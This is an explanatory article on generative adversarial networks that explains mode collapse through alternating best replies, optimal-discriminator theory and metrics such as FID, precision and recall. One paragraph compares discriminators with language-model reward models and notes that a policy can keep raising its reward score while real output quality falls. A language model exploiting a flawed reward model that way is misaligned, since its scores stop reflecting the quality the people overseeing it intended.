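# Mode collapse as a generator exploiting a discriminator's momentary weaknesses

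## How a generator and a discriminator train each other

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, uses two neural networks to produce new examples that resemble a given collection, such as photographs of faces or images of handwritten digits. The *generator* turns random numbers into samples. The *discriminator* takes in real and generated examples and outputs the probability that each is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to distinguish real examples from generated ones more accurately, and adjusts the generator so that the discriminator gives its samples higher probabilities. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police.

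GANs can produce sharp, convincing images, but the generator often ends up making only a few kinds of output, a failure called mode collapse. One common explanation is that the discriminator is still learning, so at any moment it scores some outputs too highly, and the generator concentrates on those.

### The value function

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training repeatedly computes a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly, and then takes a gradient step, which moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

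The generator $G$ takes a list of random numbers $z$, which comes from a simple fixed distribution $p_z$ such as a bell curve, and returns a sample $G(z)$. Running many values of $z$ through $G$ produces a distribution of outputs, $p_G$. Chen (2026), in *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*, calls this distribution implicit: anyone can draw samples from it, but usually nobody can compute the probability it gives to a particular image. The real examples come from another distribution, $p_{\text{data}}$. The discriminator's output for an example $x$ is $D(x)$, a number between 0 and 1. A single quantity, the value function, ties these together:

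$$V(G,D)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, here over real examples in the first term and over random inputs in the second, and the logarithms are natural ones. Both terms are at most zero. A discriminator that outputs 0.9 for every real example and 0.1 for every generated one achieves $2\log 0.9$, about −0.21. One that outputs ½ for everything achieves $-\log 4$, about −1.39. The discriminator's training raises $V$ and the generator's training lowers it, so the goal is

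$$\min_G\max_D V(G,D).$$

The maximum over discriminators is inside the minimum over generators, so each candidate generator is paired with the best possible discriminator against it. The solution is the generator whose best discriminator achieves the lowest value.

Only the second term depends on $G$, and it contains no real examples. The generator therefore learns about the data only through the discriminator, as Goodfellow (2016) points out in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*. The discriminator also scores each sample separately, regardless of what else the generator produces.

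### The ideal discriminator

Suppose the generator stays fixed and the discriminator can take any value at any point, independently of its values elsewhere. The value function then becomes a sum over all possible examples:

$$V(G,D)=\int \big[p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x)+p_G(x)\log(1-D(x))\big]\,dx$$

Each $x$ contributes its own piece, so each $D(x)$ has its own best value. Write $a$ for $p_{\text{data}}(x)$, $b$ for $p_G(x)$ and $d$ for $D(x)$. The expression $a\log d+b\log(1-d)$ peaks where its derivative, $a/d-b/(1-d)$, equals zero, which happens at $d=a/(a+b)$. The optimal discriminator is therefore

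$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_G(x)}.$$

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, interprets the formula statistically. If a fair coin flip determines whether a sample $x$ is drawn from the data (heads) or the generator (tails), then $D^*(x)$ is the probability, given $x$, that the coin landed heads.

The ideal discriminator $D^*$ gives a lower score to a digit that the generator overproduces, even if every image is perfect, because its formula includes how often the generator produces each digit. If the data are half zeros and half ones, and the generator draws both digits perfectly but produces 10 percent zeros and 90 percent ones, then $D^*$ is 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, for a zero and 0.5/1.4, or 0.36, for a one.

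What does the generator minimize when it faces $D^*$? The answer needs two measures of the difference between distributions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from $p$ to $q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\int p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx.$$

$\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ is the average, over examples drawn from $p$, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each example is under $p$ than under $q$. It is zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise, and it depends on the order of the two distributions. For the digits, $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\|p_G)$ is 0.51 and $\mathrm{KL}(p_G\|p_{\text{data}})$ is 0.37. If the generator stopped making zeros, the first would become infinite, because real zeros would be impossible under $p_G$, while the second would rise only to 0.69.

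The Jensen–Shannon divergence removes the dependence on order by comparing both distributions with their even mixture, $m=\tfrac12(p+q)$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p\,\|\,q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

It ranges from zero, for identical distributions, to $\log 2$ (about 0.69), for distributions that never produce the same example. For the digits it is 0.10.

Now put $D^*$ into the value function. Its denominator, $p_{\text{data}}+p_G$, is twice the mixture $m$, so $\log D^*(x)$ equals $\log(p_{\text{data}}(x)/m(x))-\log 2$, and $\log(1-D^*(x))$ equals $\log(p_G(x)/m(x))-\log 2$. Averaging the first over the data and the second over the generator's samples leaves two KL divergences and two copies of $-\log 2$:

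$$V(G,D^*)=-\log 4+2\,\mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_G)$$

When the discriminator is ideal, lowering $V$ therefore means lowering the Jensen–Shannon divergence between $p_G$ and $p_{\text{data}}$. The minimum occurs only when $p_G=p_{\text{data}}$, where $D^*$ is ½ for every example. At this solution, the generator produces every kind of example in the same proportion as in the data.

Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training reaches this solution if both networks have enough capacity, the discriminator reaches its optimum after every change to the generator, and the changes are small and made directly to the distribution $p_G$. In practice, training changes the networks' parameters instead. The proof relies on convexity, roughly a bowl shape with a single lowest point, and Goodfellow notes that networks are not convex in their parameters.

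### Alternating steps and the modified loss

Nor does the discriminator attain its optimum. Goodfellow and colleagues ruled that out on two grounds: training it to completion for each generator step would cost far too much computation, and on a finite dataset it would memorize the training examples. Goodfellow later put the cost of a full maximization at tens of thousands of steps. The 2014 algorithm instead repeats a short cycle:

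1. Draw a small batch of real examples and a small batch of generated ones, and take a gradient step that raises $V$ by changing the discriminator's parameters only.
2. After $k$ such steps, draw fresh random inputs and take one gradient step that lowers $V$ by changing the generator's parameters only.

The experiments in "Generative Adversarial Nets" (2014) used $k=1$, meaning one discriminator update per generator update, which is the setting that requires the least computation. The paper predicted that the discriminator would stay near its optimum as long as the generator changed slowly enough.

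Most implementations also alter the generator's loss. The discriminator computes its output by squashing a raw score into the range from 0 to 1. As that score rises, the original loss, $\log(1-D(G(z)))$, falls at a rate equal to $D(G(z))$. Early in training, the generator's samples are poor and $D(G(z))$ is close to zero, so the loss is nearly flat. A sample with $D=0.01$ yields a slope of only 0.01 in size. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested minimizing $-\log D(G(z))$, whose slope has size $1-D$, or 0.99 for the same sample. According to *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (Fedus, Rosca and colleagues, 2017), the original paper's code used this "non-saturating" loss for the published experiments, and it became the default in later work.

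With this change, the goal is still for generated samples to be indistinguishable from real ones. But the two networks no longer optimize the same quantity in opposite directions, and the Jensen–Shannon result no longer describes what the generator's steps reduce. *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* (2020) shows that they instead reduce a softened form of $\mathrm{KL}(p_G\|p_{\text{data}})$. The KL divergence in this order stayed finite when the generator in the example stopped producing zeros.

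### A snapshot in place of the optimum

With either loss, each generator step follows the slope of the loss as if the discriminator $D$ were fixed, although $D$ will change at the next step. Raising $k$ gives the generator a better-trained discriminator, but Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) stress in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* that each generator step still treats it as fixed.

If the discriminator were exactly optimal, this shortcut would do no harm over a very small step. At a maximum, small adjustments to $D$ leave $V$ unchanged, so ignoring them gives the right slope. The shortcut causes problems when $D$ is short of its optimum, or when the generator moves far enough to shift that optimum. In the digits example, the second problem occurs if the generator swings from 10 to 90 percent zeros while the discriminator stays at its optimum for 10 percent. The true Jensen–Shannon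 divergence is still 0.10, since the generator has swapped one imbalance for its mirror image. But the old discriminator still outputs 0.83 for zeros, and $V$ falls from −1.18 to −2.26. Solving the earlier formula for the divergence would now give −0.44, although a divergence can't be negative. *GANs beyond divergence minimization* (2018) makes the general point that once the generator has moved, the quantity it was minimizing is no longer a divergence.

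In *A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs*, Franceschi, de Bézenac and colleagues (2021) find another gap in the theory, which does not define the slope that the generator follows in real training. Real training evaluates $V$ on a finite set of samples, and the discriminator can take any values between those samples without affecting $V$. In practice, the slope depends on the discriminator's architecture and on how its training has gone.

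A fixed schedule cannot always keep the discriminator close to its optimum. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) gives a simple counterexample with one real point and one generated point. The discriminator is a critic, meaning that it outputs an unbounded score instead of a probability, and this score is a weighted sum of the point's coordinates. As the generated point approaches the real one, the critic needs ever larger weights to keep their scores a given margin apart, but each gradient step changes the weights by less and less. The number of steps needed grows without limit, so any fixed $k$ is eventually too small.

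*On the Limitations of First-Order Approximation in GAN Dynamics* (Li, Madry and colleagues, 2017) compares training against an optimal discriminator with training against one that takes ordinary gradient steps. The data came from two equally weighted bell curves on a line, and the generator had only two parameters, the centers of its own two curves. The discriminator marked up to two intervals of the line as real. When the discriminator was optimal at every step, the generator provably converged to the data from essentially any starting point. When the discriminator took gradient steps, the outcome depended on where training began. Some runs succeeded, some oscillated until both of the generator's curves sat in the same place, and some stalled at a wrong answer. Most runs from random starting points failed, and giving the discriminator many more steps than the generator did not reliably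 fix this.

Yet training the discriminator more fully does not always help the generator. Fedus and colleagues placed the data on one line in a high-dimensional space and started the generator on a parallel line. The two distributions do not overlap, so their Jensen–Shannon divergence is at its maximum and provides no gradient to move the generator toward the data. A generator trained with the non-saturating loss still reached the data, but it did worse with 100 discriminator steps per generator step than with 1, 5 or 10. Fedus and colleagues conclude that the divergence describes where training should end but reveals little about how training gets there. In Li and colleagues' setting, by contrast, the bell curves overlap everywhere, so the optimal discriminator always gives the generator a useful slope.

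Goodfellow likens the generator in a GAN to a model trained by reinforcement learning, which receives a reward for each output instead of a correct answer to copy. The generator's reward is unusual because it changes as the discriminator learns. Developers of language models use a similar set-up, in which the model being trained is called the *policy* and its reward comes from a *reward model*, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of outputs to score outputs in their place. Discriminators and reward models are both *learned evaluators*, trained models whose scores another model is trained to raise. A discriminator is a co-trained evaluator because it keeps learning from the generator's latest samples. A reward model often stays frozen while the policy trains against it, and the policy's score can then keep rising after the real quality of its outputs has begun to fall.

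## What mode collapse is and how it is measured

Mode collapse varies in severity. In complete collapse, the generator returns nearly the same output for every random input. Goodfellow describes this as rare in practice and partial collapse as common. In partial collapse, the generator makes many images with the same colors or textures, or many views of the same dog.

The name refers to the modes of a distribution, its separate clusters of high probability. In MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, each of the ten digits forms a mode. A generator may stop producing some digits altogether, or produce all ten but draw each in only one style. Metz and colleagues test for these losses separately, but the two can occur together. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) compares two GANs that had both collapsed to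 the digit 1. One drew only upright 1s, while the other kept slightly more variety by also drawing tilted ones.

Goodfellow defines mode collapse as the generator mapping several different random inputs to the same output. Lin, Khetan and colleagues (2017), in *PacGAN*, point out that modes can be lost without this happening, and that it can happen without any loss of modes. For an example of the latter, suppose the inputs and the data are both uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and $G(z)=|2z-1|$. The inputs 0.1 and 0.9 both give 0.8, yet the outputs match the data distribution exactly. Lin and colleagues therefore consider only the distribution of outputs.

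### A definition without modes

Photographs do not come with a list of modes, so Lin and colleagues leave modes out of their definition. Write $P$ for the data distribution and $Q$ for the generator's. The pair shows $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ mode collapse, where $0\le\varepsilon<\delta\le1$, if there is a set $S$ of possible outputs with

$$P(S)\ge\delta\quad\text{and}\quad Q(S)\le\varepsilon.$$

If a tenth of the data are zeros and the generator never draws a zero, the pair shows (0, 0.1) mode collapse. A larger $\delta$ and a smaller $\varepsilon$ mean a more severe collapse. Any two different distributions satisfy the definition for some $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, so these values matter more than the label "mode collapse".

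Lin and colleagues illustrate the definition with data spread uniformly over the interval from 0 to 1. One generator, $Q_1$, is uniform on [0.2, 1]. Another, $Q_2$, covers the whole interval but has density 0.6 on the lower half and 1.4 on the upper half. Both are 0.2 from the data in total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set. For $Q_1$, the gap is largest on [0, 0.2], which has probability 0.2 under the data distribution $P$ and 0 under $Q_1$. For $Q_2$, it is largest on the lower half, which has probability 0.5 under $P$ and 0.3 under $Q_2$.

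Only $Q_1$ omits a region entirely, so only $Q_1$ shows (0, 0.2) mode collapse. The density of $Q_2$ never falls below 0.6, so any set that holds 20 percent of the data receives at least 12 percent of the generator's output, and the worst mode collapse $Q_2$ shows at $\delta=0.2$ is (0.12, 0.2). A loss equal to the total variation distance would be the same for both generators, whereas the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.075 for $Q_1$ and 0.021 for $Q_2$. Lin and colleagues use the definition to analyze discriminators that judge several samples together.

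If a generator produces some kinds of sample too rarely, it must produce others too often. Lin and colleagues call this excess "mode augmentation" and note that most papers count both the shortage and the excess as mode collapse.

### Failures that resemble mode collapse

A generator that memorizes its training set produces nothing new but may keep all of the set's variety, while a collapsed generator may produce only a few images, none of which appear in the training set.

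Training can also diverge, meaning that the two networks never settle. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (Barnett, 2018) distinguishes mode collapse from "failure to improve," in which the samples stop getting better because the parameters never reach good values or the generator's gradient vanishes. Such a run may produce varied but poor samples, whereas a collapsed generator can make excellent images. The two problems overlap in practice. Goodfellow calls mode collapse probably the most common harmful form of non-convergence, since generators often move from one kind of sample to another without settling.

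"Model collapse" now usually means a decline across successive models, each trained on data that earlier models generated. Synthetic training data causes the loss of variety in that case, whereas mode collapse can occur even when every training example is real. Older papers use the two terms less consistently, and Metz and colleagues write "model collapse" when they mean mode collapse.

### Why looking at samples misses it

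In 2016, Metz and colleagues listed human judgment of sample quality among the leading ways to evaluate GANs, but warned that it cannot detect missing modes when there are more modes than samples shown. Suppose the data have 1,000 equally common modes and a researcher looks at 64 samples. The samples would cover about 62 modes on average if the generator were perfect, and about 60 if it had lost half of the modes.

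Mode collapse can even make samples look better, because a generator that keeps only the most common modes produces more typical images and can use all its capacity for generating them well.

Metz and colleagues demonstrated the problem on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes. They trained a standard GAN and three versions whose generators took account of the discriminator's next 1, 5 or 10 updates. Samples from all four looked about equally good. For each of 1,280 training images, the researchers then searched for the random input that brought each generator's output closest to the image. Of the four, the standard GAN came closest for 0.63 percent of the images, while the version with 10 updates came closest for 61 percent. Random pairs of samples from the standard GAN were also more alike than random pairs of real photographs.

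### Counting modes

Researchers can count modes directly when they use artificial data. Lin and colleagues used a ring of eight narrow bell-shaped clusters and a five-by-five grid of such clusters. They drew 2,500 samples from each trained generator and counted a mode as found if at least one sample fell within three standard deviations of its center. Over ten runs, a standard GAN found an average of 6.3 of the 8 modes on the ring and 17.3 of the 25 on the grid.

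A mode counts as found if it receives a single sample, although an even split on the grid would give each mode 100. A generator could therefore find all 25 modes while putting almost all of its output into one. Researchers often also report the proportion of samples within three standard deviations of any center, which is 98.9 percent for the real data. A generator that always returned the center of one cluster would get 100 percent, because this measure scores each sample separately, as the discriminator does, so repetition cannot lower it.

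Stacked MNIST applies the same idea to images. Each example combines three randomly chosen digits, one in each of the red, green and blue channels, which gives 1,000 combinations. A separately trained classifier labels the digit in each channel of about 26,000 generated images, and the score is the number of combinations that appear at least once. The classifier assigns a digit even to an unreadable image, so poor images can add to the score.

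The result also depends heavily on the size of the networks. In tests by Metz and colleagues, a standard GAN produced 31 combinations on average when its discriminator was a quarter the size of its generator, and 628 when it was half the size. Networks of more ordinary size produced all 1,000 in their tests. A count on stacked MNIST is therefore meaningful only when compared with counts from other methods that use the same networks and training.

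To also measure the balance between modes, researchers assign each sample to a mode and compute the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, where $q$ is the generator's distribution over the modes and $p$ is the data's. This is called the reverse KL divergence because the generator's distribution comes first. On stacked MNIST, a generator that spreads its output evenly over $K$ of the 1,000 digit combinations scores $\log(1000/K)$. Lin and colleagues list a result for DCGAN, a widely used convolutional GAN, of 99 combinations and a reverse KL of 3.40. The output was therefore uneven, since an even spread over 99 combinations would score 2.31 and a score of 3.40 corresponds to an even spread over about 33.

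As the earlier example of zeros and ones showed, the KL divergence in this order can increase only slightly when modes are missing. Losing a mode that makes up 1 percent of the data adds only about 0.01 if the other modes stay in the right proportions to each other.

Neither the count nor the reverse KL reflects variety within a mode. Metz and colleagues measured this variety by coloring each MNIST digit with a color drawn at random from a three-dimensional normal distribution, then comparing the distribution of colors in the generated digits with the original. The shortage of colors was almost invisible, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence ranged from 0.034 to 0.095 for standard GANs of different sizes.

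### Inception score and FID

Most image collections have no known list of modes, so researchers turned to measures based on Inception, a network trained to classify photographs. The Inception score is

$$\mathrm{IS}=\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_G}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(y\,|\,x)\,\|\,p(y))\big]\Big),$$

where $p(y\,|\,x)$ is the classifier's distribution over labels for image $x$ and $p(y)$ is its average over all generated images. The score is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the labels vary from image to image. But a generator that memorized one clear image for each class, and produced them equally often, would get the highest possible score. The formula also contains no real images. Sajjadi and colleagues took five classes of CIFAR-10 as the target data and scored sets of photographs that covered more and more classes. The Inception score generally kept rising even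 after the sets began to include classes outside the target.

The Fréchet Inception distance, or FID, does use real images. It compares Inception's internal features for the two sets, using only the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of each:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

The subscripts stand for real and generated, $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and a lower value is better. Missing classes usually raise the FID, but it compares only means and covariances, so it can't detect every kind of collapse. For example, if a generator produces only every other cluster of the eight-cluster ring, the same formula applied directly to the coordinates gives zero, because the four remaining clusters have the same mean and covariance as all eight.

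A single score also cannot distinguish one kind of failure from another. In Sajjadi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, a set of images missing one of the five target classes had about the same FID as a set with one extra class. They also found two GANs trained on MNIST that both had an FID of 49. One produced clear images of only some digits, while the other produced poor images of all ten.

### Precision and recall

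Sajjadi and colleagues proposed separating the two problems. Precision measures how much of the generator's output belongs to the data distribution, and recall measures how much of the data distribution the generator covers. Formally, $Q$ has precision $\alpha$ at recall $\beta$ if the two distributions share a component $\mu$ such that

$$P=\beta\mu+(1-\beta)\nu_P\quad\text{and}\quad Q=\alpha\mu+(1-\alpha)\nu_Q.$$

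Here $\nu_P$ is the part of the data that the generator misses, and $\nu_Q$ is the part of its output that does not match the data. Different choices of $\mu$ give different pairs of precision and recall, which form a curve. For $Q_1$, taking $\mu=Q_1$ gives a precision of 1 at a recall of 0.8, and no choice gives a higher recall because a fifth of the data lies outside the range of $Q_1$. $Q_2$ can reach a recall of 1, with $\mu=P$, but only at a precision of 0.6.

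Researchers must estimate these quantities from samples. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) introduced a popular method, which draws a ball around each generated sample, just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest generated neighbor. Recall is the proportion of real samples inside at least one of these balls. Precision is the proportion of generated samples inside at least one ball drawn the same way around the real samples. The distances are usually between features from a trained network, since raw pixels are a poor guide to similarity. *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (2024) applies both measures to language models.

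An outlier among the generated samples can distort the estimate, because it is far from its neighbors and its huge ball may contain many real images that the generator cannot produce. A related measure, coverage, avoids this by drawing the balls around real samples and reporting the proportion of balls that contain at least one generated sample. But Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, explain that a few generated samples can fall inside many overlapping balls, which hides a shortage of generated samples in a crowded region. Their alternative gives a ball full credit only if it contains at least $k$ generated samples. They rescale the total so that replacing 10 percent of a perfect set with bad samples lowers the score by 10 percentage points.

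Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six measures of diversity on artificial data with ten modes. They removed nine of the modes from the generated set, either one at a time or by shrinking all nine together. Four measures responded properly when modes were removed one at a time and three when they shrank together, but only coverage and a probabilistic version of recall did so in both cases. The nearest-neighbor recall described above failed when the modes shrank together, probably because the few samples left in each mode have distant neighbors and therefore large balls. All six measures also failed many other checks, and Räisä and colleagues conclude that none can establish whether a model is good in absolute terms.

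### Counting duplicates

*Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) estimated how many distinct images a generator can produce. Its method relies on the birthday paradox. Among 23 people, there is an even chance that two share a birthday, and a sample of around $\sqrt N$ from $N$ equally likely outcomes will probably contain a duplicate. *Do GANs learn the distribution?* (Arora, Risteski and Zhang) later combined this method with new theory.

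The test works as follows:

1. Draw $s$ images from the generator.
2. Use an automatic measure of similarity to pick out the 20 closest pairs.
3. Look at those pairs and decide whether any are near-duplicates.
4. Repeat with new batches. If about half of them contain a duplicate, estimate the number of distinct images as $s^2$.

Arora and Zhang first applied the test to GANs trained on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. For DCGAN, batches of about 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half the time, which suggests that it could produce at most about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than in the training set. This estimate is on the high side, because the figure would be about 115,000 if every face were equally likely. ALI, a GAN with an additional network that maps images back to random inputs, needed batches of about 1,000 to produce duplicates as often, which suggests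 about a million distinct faces. That is five times the size of the trainingset but far less than the variety of human faces.

A second experiment used a GAN that generates CIFAR-10 images of a requested class. Duplicates appeared in batches of 50 for cars and frogs, and in batches of 500 for airplanes, birds, deer and ships. The estimated number of distinct images therefore ranges from 2,500 to 250,000 per class. In both experiments, the closest training images looked different from the duplicates, so memorization does not explain the repetition.

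*Theoretical Limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures* (2017) describes the test as free of false positives because a person confirms every duplicate. The automatic measure may miss some duplicates, which would make the estimate too high. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) notes that the calculation assumes all images are equally likely. If one image had a probability of 10 percent, a batch of 20 would contain it at least twice about 61 percent of the time, however many other images the generator could make. Arora and Zhang reply that such an imbalance is itself a failure.

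The test works only on clear images. Arora and Zhang could not apply it reliably to variational autoencoders, another kind of generative model, because the generated faces were too blurry to compare. For bedroom images, the closest pairs were mostly corrupted images with the same noise pattern, and the closest clean pairs did not look alike.

A generator can avoid duplicates and still miss modes. One that drew only the digit 1, but in a million different ways, would do well on the birthday test while covering just one of MNIST's ten modes.

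## Why the best reply to a fixed discriminator is a single output

In game theory, a *best reply* is the choice that gives one player the best result while the other player's choice stays fixed. Against a fixed discriminator, a generator can do no better than to return the same output every time. One common explanation of mode collapse combines this fact with the way the two networks take turns:

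1. The discriminator scores each sample on its own, so an output keeps its score however many copies of it the generator makes.
2. Each generator step treats the discriminator as fixed, and so shifts the generator toward the output with the highest score.
3. The discriminator adjusts to the new excess only afterwards, and by then some other output has the highest score.

If all three hold, the generator concentrates on one output, abandons it for another, and never covers both at once.

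### A loss without a penalty for repetition

Suppose there is a finite list of possible outputs. With $D$ fixed, the value function becomes

$$V(G,D)=C+\sum_x p_G(x)\log(1-D(x)),$$

where $C$ is the average over real examples, which the generator cannot change. Every output $x$ has a fixed cost, $\log(1-D(x))$, and the generator's loss is the average of these costs, weighted by how often it makes each output. In other words, the loss is linear in $p_G$. An average cannot be lower than its lowest entry, so the generator does best by putting all its probability on the output with the highest score.

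For example, suppose $D$ is 0.6 for output A and 0.5 for output B. The generator's loss is −0.92 for A and −0.69 for B, so an even mix of the two gives an average loss of −0.80. Each sample that the generator switches from B to A lowers this average by the same amount, no matter how many it has already switched.

Barnett proved the result for continuous data, after several papers had stated it without proof. The proof assumes that $D$ is continuous and that the possible outputs form a closed and bounded set, as images with pixel values between 0 and 1 do. These conditions guarantee that some output has the highest score. If several outputs tie, any mixture of them is equally good. The non-saturating loss leads to the same conclusion, because $-\log D$ also falls as $D$ rises.

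The ideal discriminator $D^*$ penalizes overproduction only because it changes when $p_G$ changes. Once the discriminator stays fixed, that penalty disappears.

A single gradient step moves the generator only part of the way to its best reply. Metz and colleagues describe each step as "a partial collapse towards a delta function," meaning a distribution with all its probability at one point. In the original GAN paper, Goodfellow and colleagues had already warned that training the generator too much without updating the discriminator would map too many random inputs to the same output, which they called "the Helvetica scenario."

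### A cycle with two outputs

In the smallest example, half the data are A and half are B. The generator starts out making slightly too many A's, and the two networks then take turns moving all the way to their best replies.

| Generator's output | $D^*(A)$ | $D^*(B)$ | Generator's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% A, 49% B | 0.495 | 0.505 | only B |
| only B | 1 | 1/3 | only A |
| only A | 1/3 | 1 | only B |

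The last two rows then repeat forever. When the generator makes only A, two thirds of the A's that reach the discriminator come from the generator, so the best score for A is 1/3. Every B is real, so the best score for B is 1. The generator switches to B, and its non-saturating loss drops from 1.10 to zero. The discriminator's next update raises the loss back to 1.10. The Jensen–Shannon divergence from the data stays at 0.22 throughout, so the drops in loss bring the generator no closer to the data.

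*Fictitious GAN* (Ge, Xia and colleagues, 2018) shows that the same cycle occurs however the data are split between two outputs. If 90 percent of the data are A and the generator makes only A, the discriminator gives A a score of 0.47 and B a score of 1, so the generator switches entirely to B. It then alternates between A and B, so even its average over many turns is half A and half B instead of 90 to 10.

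In these examples the discriminator reaches its optimum at every turn. The cycle can therefore occur without errors in the discriminator's training, as long as the generator makes a large move before the discriminator can respond. Metz and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors, where a player who always answers the opponent's last move cycles through the same moves. They also observed a standard GAN moving from one cluster to the next on a ring of eight, though it took ordinary gradient steps rather than full best replies.

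### Min-max and max-min

Goodfellow explains mode collapse through the order of the two optimizations. In $\min_G\max_D V$, each generator is matched against the best discriminator for opposing it, so a generator with a single output does badly. In $\max_D\min_G V$, each discriminator is matched against the best generator for opposing it, and by the argument above that generator can map every random input to the same output. Gradient training does not clearly favor either order. Goodfellow suggests that GANs are meant to solve the first problem but often behave as if they were solving the second.

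How different are the two problems? In the idealized game, where each network can represent anything, they have the same value. The max-min value follows from the linearity argument. Against a given $D$, the generator's best reply leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)]+\log\big(1-\max_x D(x)\big).$$

Raising all the lower scores to match the highest increases the first term and doesn't change the second. The best discriminator therefore gives every example the same score $d$, which makes the value $\log d+\log(1-d)$. This expression peaks at $d=\tfrac12$, where it equals $-\log 4$, the same as the min-max value.

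Ge and colleagues derive this equality from Sion's minimax theorem, which gives conditions under which the order of the two optimizations does not matter. The theorem applies because the value function is linear in the generator's distribution and concave (shaped like an upside-down bowl) in the discriminator's scores. They also prove that the game has only one equilibrium, or pair of choices that are best replies to each other. It is the ideal solution, in which the generator matches the data and the discriminator always outputs ½.

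The two orders require different things of the generator. Only a generator that matches the data solves the min-max problem. But Barnett points out that every generator is a best reply to a discriminator that always outputs ½, even a generator that always returns the same image. Such a generator is not part of an equilibrium, because the discriminator could respond to it with something better than ½. In the two-output game, the discriminator would assign 1/3 to the output the generator produces and 1 to the other.

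At equilibrium, the discriminator's scores enforce variety only because they would change if variety were lost, and a generator step that holds the discriminator fixed doesn't account for that change. Even a tiny difference in scores also upsets the balance. If the discriminator gives A a score of 0.501 and everything else 0.5, the generator's only best reply is to produce A every time.

For real networks, the two values can differ. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the classical conditions for swapping the order of the two optimizations fail when the players are neural networks. A small example in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) has three equally likely real points, evenly spaced on a circle. The generator can produce only one point, at any angle. The discriminator's score is a narrow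 bump that it can center anywhere. Up to a constant, the value is the average score of the real points minus the score of the generated point.

If the discriminator moves last, it centers the bump on a real point away from the generated one, and the value is about 1/3. If the generator moves last, it places its point under the bump, and the value is about −2/3. Alternating best replies therefore keep moving around the circle without end. Goodfellow's account is literally true here, but the lack of variety is built into the example, since this generator could never produce all three points. Limits on what the networks can represent are a separate possible cause of collapse.

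### Outputs that move together

*Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) gives a related account based on the gradients that the generator receives. For each sample, the discriminator's gradient gives the direction in which a small change would raise that sample's score. Since the discriminator processes each sample alone, nothing coordinates these directions or makes the samples less alike. Near a collapse, the gradients for many similar samples point the same way, so all the outputs "race toward a single point" that the discriminator currently scores as highly realistic.

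The discriminator then learns that this point comes from the generator, and the point's score falls. But by then the outputs are identical. The discriminator's gradient depends only on the output, so it is the same for all of them and moves them all to the same new point. Salimans and colleagues conclude that this point can keep moving forever without the outputs spreading out again.

This gives a reason why collapse is hard to undo even after the discriminator has caught up, which the two-output cycle does not. But the account is informal and somewhat too strong. The gradients act on the outputs through the generator's parameters, and a change in the parameters can move $G(z)$ by different amounts for different inputs $z$. Identical outputs may therefore drift apart again, although nothing in the loss rewards this.

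### Wrong scores and blindness to repetition

When a generator collapses, it exploits the discriminator's inability to detect repetition by looking at one image at a time. Suppose the generator always returns the same flawless photograph of a dog, and the discriminator, trained before this began, gives it a high score. The score is correct for that photograph alone, because it looks exactly like a real one.

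An evaluator that judged single images perfectly would have the same problem. If a fixed evaluator output ½ for every image that could have come from the data and 0 for every other image, a generator that always returned the same good image would score as well as one that matched the data. If the evaluator scored some good images slightly higher than others, a generator that returned only the highest-scoring image would score higher than one that matched the data.

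A discriminator can also misjudge a single sample, for instance by giving a high score to a smeared face. A generator that exploits this mistake produces bad images, whereas one that exploits a failure to detect repetition can produce excellent images that are all alike. Judging individual images more accurately would correct the first problem but not the second.

Actual discriminators probably have both weaknesses. Goodfellow warns that neural networks tend to give overconfident scores, especially to inputs constructed to fool them, and the generator's training searches for such inputs. In one of Metz and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, a collapsed generator cycled through blobs that only vaguely resembled digits, which a good judge of single images would have rejected. But the argument from linearity does not depend on the discriminator making such mistakes.

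*A Novel Framework for Selection of GANs for an Application* (2020) states that the discriminator evaluates authenticity and not diversity. That is true at any one moment, but a discriminator that keeps learning lowers the score of an output that appears too often. In the two-output cycle, the score of 1 for B was correct when the discriminator learned it, because every B so far had been real. It became wrong when the generator switched to B, and the next update lowered it to 1/3.

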